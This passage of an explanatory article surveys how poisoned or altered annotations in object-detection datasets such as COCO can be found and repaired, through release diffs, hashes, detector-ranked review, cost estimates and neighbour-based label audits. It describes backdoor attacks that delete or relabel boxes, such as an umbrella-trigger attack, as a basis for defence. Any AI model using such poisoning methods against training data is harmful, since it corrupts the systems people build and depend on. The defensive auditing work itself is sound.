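The subgroup test is weakest against untargeted poisoning, in which the attacker only wants to make the detector worse overall. Such an attack needs no trigger, so the edits don't have to have any feature in common. Luo and colleagues call their attack untargeted because it affects objects of any class, but it uses the white patch as a trigger. An auditor can therefore test the objects that carry the patch as a group.

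An audit of totals covers much of this gap if the attacker deletes boxes at random. Wu and colleagues found that random deletion does little harm in small amounts. Larger amounts are easy to notice. If an attacker removed only 5% of COCO's boxes, an auditor who knew the clean rate would have an 80% chance of detecting the deletion after checking about 370 objects.

An attacker who wanted to damage one class, such as motorcycles, would also leave a pattern. With only 80 classes to test, four misses out of four objects in a class would be enough to detect it if that class had the average background miss rate.

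An attacker who deletes boxes across many classes, choosing them for the damage their removal would do, is harder to detect. Jha and colleagues found that planting a backdoor in a classifier took only about a tenth as many wrong labels when they were chosen carefully as when they were chosen at random. If a similar method could lower a detector's general accuracy, the edits could be too few to noticeably change the total number of errors and too scattered to stand out in any group, so an auditor would have to find them one at a time.

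## Checking and repairing individual annotations

An auditor who has the official COCO release can find every edit in a re-hosted copy. A program compares the two annotation files line by line and lists each box that someone removed, added or relabelled. COCO's ordinary errors are in both files, so they don't appear in the list and can't hide a poisoner's edits.

### Comparing a copy with the official release

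Each annotation in COCO has an ID number and records the image, the class and the position of the box, so a program can compare a copy of the dataset with the official release. If an official ID is missing from the copy, someone deleted the box. If the copy contains a new ID, someone added a box, and if an old ID has a new class name, someone relabelled it. If the copy has different numbering, the program can match boxes by image, class and coordinates instead. Pascal VOC has a separate annotation file for each image, but the same comparison works there.

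After the umbrella attack, the list would contain up to 3,645 deletions, each of a person under an umbrella. An audit of totals has to check about 40,000 objects to notice that attack, but the comparison doesn't require anyone to look at a photograph. It assumes that the official release is sound, because it can't reveal edits made before publication.

A cryptographic hash is a faster check. It is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing a single character in the file produces a different string. Comparing two files' hashes shows whether the files differ, but not where. The reference hash has to come from the dataset's makers or another trusted source, because anyone who re-hosts an altered file can publish a matching hash for it.

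Few datasets seem to come with hashes. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) examined datasets that consist of web addresses, from which each user downloads the images, and found hashes in only two, PubFig and FaceScrub. The researchers suggested hashes to the maintainers of all the datasets they studied, and added a hash check to a common download tool. The check stops anyone from swapping an image unnoticed, but it also rejects images with harmless changes. COCO's annotation files are fixed, so a hash check wouldn't wrongly reject them.

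Re-hosting is common and usually harmless. On the sharing site Hugging Face, the user presencesw re-uploaded COCO's images and its 253-megabyte annotation archive as *coco*. Nothing suggests that this copy differs from the original, but a visitor can't confirm from the page that the two match. The word "verified" beside the upload refers to its digital signature, not to the annotations.

Some altered copies are openly labelled. The forum post *Noisy labels for instance segmentation (COCO-format)* announces COCO-N, a set of deliberately faulty COCO annotations for research. It has the same format as the official file, so users can switch to it by changing one file path, and a training program would accept it without a warning if someone later saved it under the official name.

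There seems to be no public record of anyone poisoning a re-hosted copy of COCO or Pascal VOC. There is more evidence of poor record-keeping. *Copycats* (2024), a study of medical image datasets on Kaggle and Hugging Face, found that the platforms' governance falls short of recommended practice for sharing and documenting data.

### When there is no exact original

A copy of a dataset can differ from the original even if nobody tampered with it. In *Issue with Keypoints Pose Dataset Download*, a user of Roboflow's platform reports that some annotations changed between correcting them and downloading them again, and that the platform trimmed annotations to fit inside the image. This is a single complaint with no confirmed cause, but trimming alone would fill a line-by-line comparison with harmless changes. An auditor can filter out most of these by matching boxes with a tolerance. If a box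 is 100 pixels wide and extends 5 pixels beyond the edge of the image, trimming it leaves an IoU of 0.95 with the original. A list of only the original boxes whose best IoU with any box in the copy is below 0.9 would leave out this box but still include a deleted one.

Honest re-annotations, such as the one by Sama, are harder to compare with the original because they change so much. In the 2026 re-annotation of COCO's validation images, reviewers had to check 3,057 original boxes, or 8.3% of the total, that had no counterpart in the new version. At that rate, a re-annotation of the training images would leave about 71,000 such boxes, and the umbrella attack's 3,645 deletions would make up only one in twenty of the boxes to check.

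The list is still much shorter than the dataset. At the 2026 project's box-checking pace of 6.9 seconds per box, one person could check all 75,000 entries in about 145 hours. The auditor could also keep every original box unless a reviewer confirms that it is wrong. A planted deletion would then take effect only if the reviewer also failed to see the person.

New labels from a contractor have no earlier version to compare with, and neither does a public dataset if its original source disappears. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) describes a stroke-prediction model trained on images from Kaggle. Many of the images actually showed people with Bell's palsy, which paralyses part of the face. The journal *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper in June 2026, stating that the dataset "can no longer be verified through its original source",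 and has since retracted two more papers that relied on the flagged datasets. Nobody has suggested sabotage, but researchers couldn't have ruled it out by comparison because they had no trustworthy original.

### Repairing boxes without judging intent

Without an original copy of the annotations for comparison, someone has to check them against the photographs. The reviewer only has to decide whether each annotation is right, which is easier than investigating who caused an error. If a visible person has no box, the reviewer can draw one without knowing who left it out.

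This works because a label-only attack needs wrong annotations. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, makes the same distinction for image classifiers. Checking whether labels match their images is a natural defence against attacks that use wrong labels. When an attacker alters the images but leaves plausible labels, simple label checks fail, and defenders have to examine what the model has learned or change how they train it.

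An auditor can also screen the images for attacks that paste a visible pattern into them. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to compress and reconstruct slices of images. Slices that the network reconstructs badly may contain a pasted patch. The method uses only the images, so it can't detect a deleted box in an unaltered one.

When a reviewer can't tell whether a blurred shape is a person, they can mark the area as an ignore region, so that training skips it. Leaving the shape unlabelled would train the detector to treat it as background, and drawing a box would train the detector to report it. An auditor short of time could mark ignore regions automatically wherever an independent detector reports an unlabelled object with high confidence. This should weaken an attack that deletes labels, because the unlabelled people would no longer serve as examples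 of background, but it was not among the defences that Zhao and colleagues tried against the umbrella attack.

The cause of an error still matters when the buyer decides whether to use the same contractor again. Reviewers can also use a suspicious pattern to decide where to look next. They can repair the annotation before either decision is made.

### How well a detector narrows the search

Liezenga and colleagues assume that nobody will fully inspect a large open dataset by hand, because it's usually impractical. A detector can reduce the work by suggesting places to check. Penquitt and colleagues used their re-annotation to test how many real errors this method finds.

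The simplest method runs a detector on the images and lists every detection that has no annotated box of the same class with an IoU of at least 0.5. This produces far too many suggestions, so the next method sorts them by the detector's confidence and drops those below a cutoff. The benchmark also covers three more elaborate methods:

- MetaDetect trains a second program to estimate whether each detection is correct, and ranks unmatched detections by that estimate.
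- ObjectLab gives each image a quality score based on signs of missing, badly placed and misnamed boxes. The benchmark multiplies each detection's confidence by one minus the quality score of its image.
- Loss inspection, the method of Schubert and colleagues, ranks candidates by how strongly the detector's output disagrees with the annotations.

The table shows the results for COCO, first for all errors and then for the strict count, which leaves out small and doubtful objects.

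| Method | All errors: share found | All errors: suggestions that were right | Strict: share found | Strict: suggestions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by confidence | 51.1% | 37.9% | 44.5% | 27.3% |
| MetaDetect | 32.8% | 29.5% | 37.0% | 32.4% |
| ObjectLab | 27.9% | 34.5% | 24.7% | 23.0% |
| Loss inspection | 31.1% | 13.9% | 28.3% | 10.6% |
| Every unmatched detection | 98.3% | 2.1% | 99.9% | 0.6% |

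Plain confidence does best when all errors count. Under the strict rules, MetaDetect is marginally ahead on the F1 score, which combines the two shares:

F1 = 2 × share found × share right / (share found + share right)

For each ranking method, the benchmark reports results at the cutoff that gives the highest F1 score. Finding that cutoff requires knowing where the errors are, so an auditor with a new dataset will probably do somewhat worse.

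The choice of detector matters at least as much as the ranking method. All methods in the table except loss inspection used Grounding DINO. When Penquitt and colleagues ran every method with a weaker detector, Cascade R-CNN, ranking by confidence found only 28.9% of COCO's errors, and 21.8% of its suggestions were correct. ObjectLab did slightly better, with 29.3% and 26.7%. Loss inspection was still last among the ranking methods, but by a much smaller margin, so part of its poor result in the table comes from the detector.

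ObjectLab might also be poor at finding isolated deletions. If a detector is 90% confident about an unlabelled person, the suggestion scores 0.72 in an image with a quality score of 0.2, but only 0.09 in an image with a quality score of 0.9. A missing box lowers its image's quality score, but an image with one missing box and many good ones could still rank lower for review than an image with many errors.

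These results don't cover spurious boxes, because the benchmark counts only missing, loose and misnamed ones. Unmatched detections can't reveal spurious boxes either, since a detector that finds no object at a location outputs nothing there. Loss inspection also scores the existing boxes, so an auditor worried about spurious ones may prefer it despite its low ranking in the table.

### What the review costs

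The re-annotation found about 24,200 missing, loose and misnamed boxes in COCO's validation images. Reviewers can find about 12,400 of these errors by ranking suggestions by confidence, but they have to check roughly 32,600 suggestions, or six to seven per image. Reviewing every unmatched detection would require them to check over a million.

Reviewing the 32,600 suggestions takes about 190 hours, at 21 seconds per suggestion for eleven votes. Having two annotators draw and check a box for each error found takes another 48 hours. Re-annotating the same images completely takes about 1,660 hours at the same pace, so screening finds half of the errors in about a seventh of the time. For the training images, screening takes about 5,700 hours and costs about €25,000, compared with 39,000 hours and €176,000 for re-annotating everything.

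More careful review can cancel most of the saving. In the KITTI pedestrian audit, Penquitt and colleagues found that collecting eleven answers on whether an object was a pedestrian took 38 seconds per box, while the full procedure took 125 seconds. Drawing a box directly took 44 seconds on average. At 125 seconds each, reviewing COCO's 32,600 suggestions would take 1,130 hours. Asking only a single question about each box would take less time but add errors.

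The detectors in the pedestrian audit, YOLOX and Cascade R-CNN, also missed up to 66% of the errors. Grounding DINO's unmatched detections covered nearly every error in the later benchmark, but an auditor could realistically review only the most confident detections.

### Why simulated errors are easier to find

Before anyone had large sets of real errors, researchers tested these methods on errors they had introduced deliberately. Schubert and colleagues altered a random 20% of the boxes in selected clear daytime images from BDD100K. They deleted a quarter of these boxes, changed the class of another quarter, shifted another quarter and moved the rest to other images.

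Loss inspection scored an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.96 on the altered BDD100K boxes. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen candidate without an error, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

On real labels, only 24.5% of the method's top 200 suggestions for COCO and 11.5% of those for Pascal VOC contained an error. When Schubert and colleagues searched only for missing boxes, the shares were 61% and 71.5%. Comparing these percentages with the AUROC exaggerates the gap, because they measure different things. With more than 80,000 candidates and far fewer errors, even a method with a high AUROC produces many false alarms.

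The F1 score allows a fairer comparison. On the simulated errors, loss inspection scored 0.57 with a detector trained on the original labels and 0.36 with the same detector trained on labels containing simulated errors. In the 2026 benchmark, it scored 0.19 on COCO's real errors. The images and detectors differ, so the exact size of the gap means little, but Penquitt and colleagues also conclude that good results on simulated errors don't carry over to real ones.

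The likely reason is that random deletion gives every box the same chance of removal, whether it surrounds a cat that fills half the photograph or a bottle on a distant shelf. But real annotators tend to miss small and crowded objects, which are also difficult for a detector.

Results for larger objects support this explanation. Cascade R-CNN's unmatched detections covered 57% of all errors in COCO but 87% of those that met the strict rules. In KITTI, the share rose from 62% to 95%. But larger errors weren't always easier to separate from false alarms. With Grounding DINO, ranking by confidence found a smaller share of COCO's errors under the strict rules than without them.

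### Planted deletions may be the easier case

The umbrella attack deletes people regardless of size, so some of them must be large and obvious. Planted deletions of this kind therefore probably resemble the simulated errors more than the real ones, and a clean detector would probably find more than half of them. This is only an inference, because none of these benchmarks includes planted deletions.

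Researchers could test it with existing data. They would copy the original annotation file for COCO's validation images, which also have validated annotations, and delete the boxes of people under umbrellas from the copy. If person-umbrella pairs are as common there as in the training images, there would be about 150. A detector with no connection to the altered file would then rank its detections that match no box in that file. The researchers would compare how many of the planted deletions, the real omissions and an equal number of randomly deleted people it found for the same amount of review.

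With 150 cases, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, small enough to show a large difference. To find out whether people do as well as the program, the researchers should show reviewers the suggestions mixed together, without revealing which deletions they had planted.

Review would probably weaken the umbrella attack even if reviewers restored deleted people only at the 51% rate for ordinary errors. About 1,800 of the 3,645 deletions would remain, which is fewer than the roughly 2,200 edited boxes at which the success of the attack's relabelling version levelled off. The restored boxes should also work against the backdoor, because they give the detector correct examples of people under umbrellas. Nobody has measured how much weaker the attack would be.

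### Checking labels with a model that never saw them

A detector trained on the suspect annotations may have learned to miss the people whose boxes are missing. Dey and Islam measured a similar problem in image classification, using the label-only attack FLIP on CIFAR-10's small images. In one test, a classifier trained on the wrong labels classified dogs as cats whenever the trigger was present.

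Their simplest audit looks up the 20 pictures most similar to each picture and calculates how many have a different label:

suspicion score = neighbours with a different label / 20

If a dog is labelled "cat" and 17 of its neighbours are labelled "dog" while three are labelled "cat", the score is 0.85. The audit finds similar pictures by comparing their features, the numbers a neural network uses to describe each picture. Dey and Islam kept the audit and the labels the same and changed only the network that supplied the features.

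| Network that supplied the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public network that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| The same type of classifier, trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

With features from the poisoned classifier, the audit was barely better than guessing. Training had moved the features of the mislabelled dogs closer to those of the cats, so their neighbours no longer contradicted their labels. The last row shows that this type of classifier can produce useful features when trained on correct labels. Training on correct labels isn't a practical defence, because an auditor who had them would have nothing to check.

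Using the poisoned classifier's loss instead helped only a little, with an AUROC of 0.757. To catch 90% of the wrong labels this way, an auditor would also have to discard 29,393 correctly labeled pictures from the set of 50,000. Comparing each picture's DINOv2 features with the average for each class would reduce that number to 2,082. For detection datasets, this is another reason not to run loss inspection with a detector trained on the suspect file.

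A better detection score didn't always lead to a safer model. Dey and Islam compared the class-average audit with Confident Learning, an established method for finding wrong labels, by removing the same number of pictures with each and then retraining. Confident Learning had the higher AUROC (0.959 compared with 0.951), but the attack still succeeded in 67% of cases after its removals, compared with 26% after the class-average audit. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, but only the top-ranked pictures are removed, and Confident Learning had fewer wrong labels among them.

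Removing more of the wrong labels also eventually brought little further benefit. In tests with an attacker who knew how the defender's audit worked, an audit that caught 45% of the wrong labels produced a model only about two percentage points safer than one that caught 28%. The attacker's knowledge generally made the audits less reliable.

These findings may not hold for detection datasets. Dey and Islam tested only CIFAR-10, and DINOv2 already handles such images well, so the audit might do worse on unfamiliar images such as medical scans. They also removed images rather than correcting labels. Removing a COCO image over one bad annotation would also discard about six good ones, so correcting the annotation makes more sense.

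The audit would also need changes to work with boxes. To find relabelled objects, a program could cut out the contents of each annotated box and compare its label with those of similar cut-outs. A person labelled "stop sign" should then stand out, because most similar cut-outs would be labelled "person". A deleted box leaves nothing to cut out, so the program would have to run an independent detector and look for detections that resemble labelled people but have no label.
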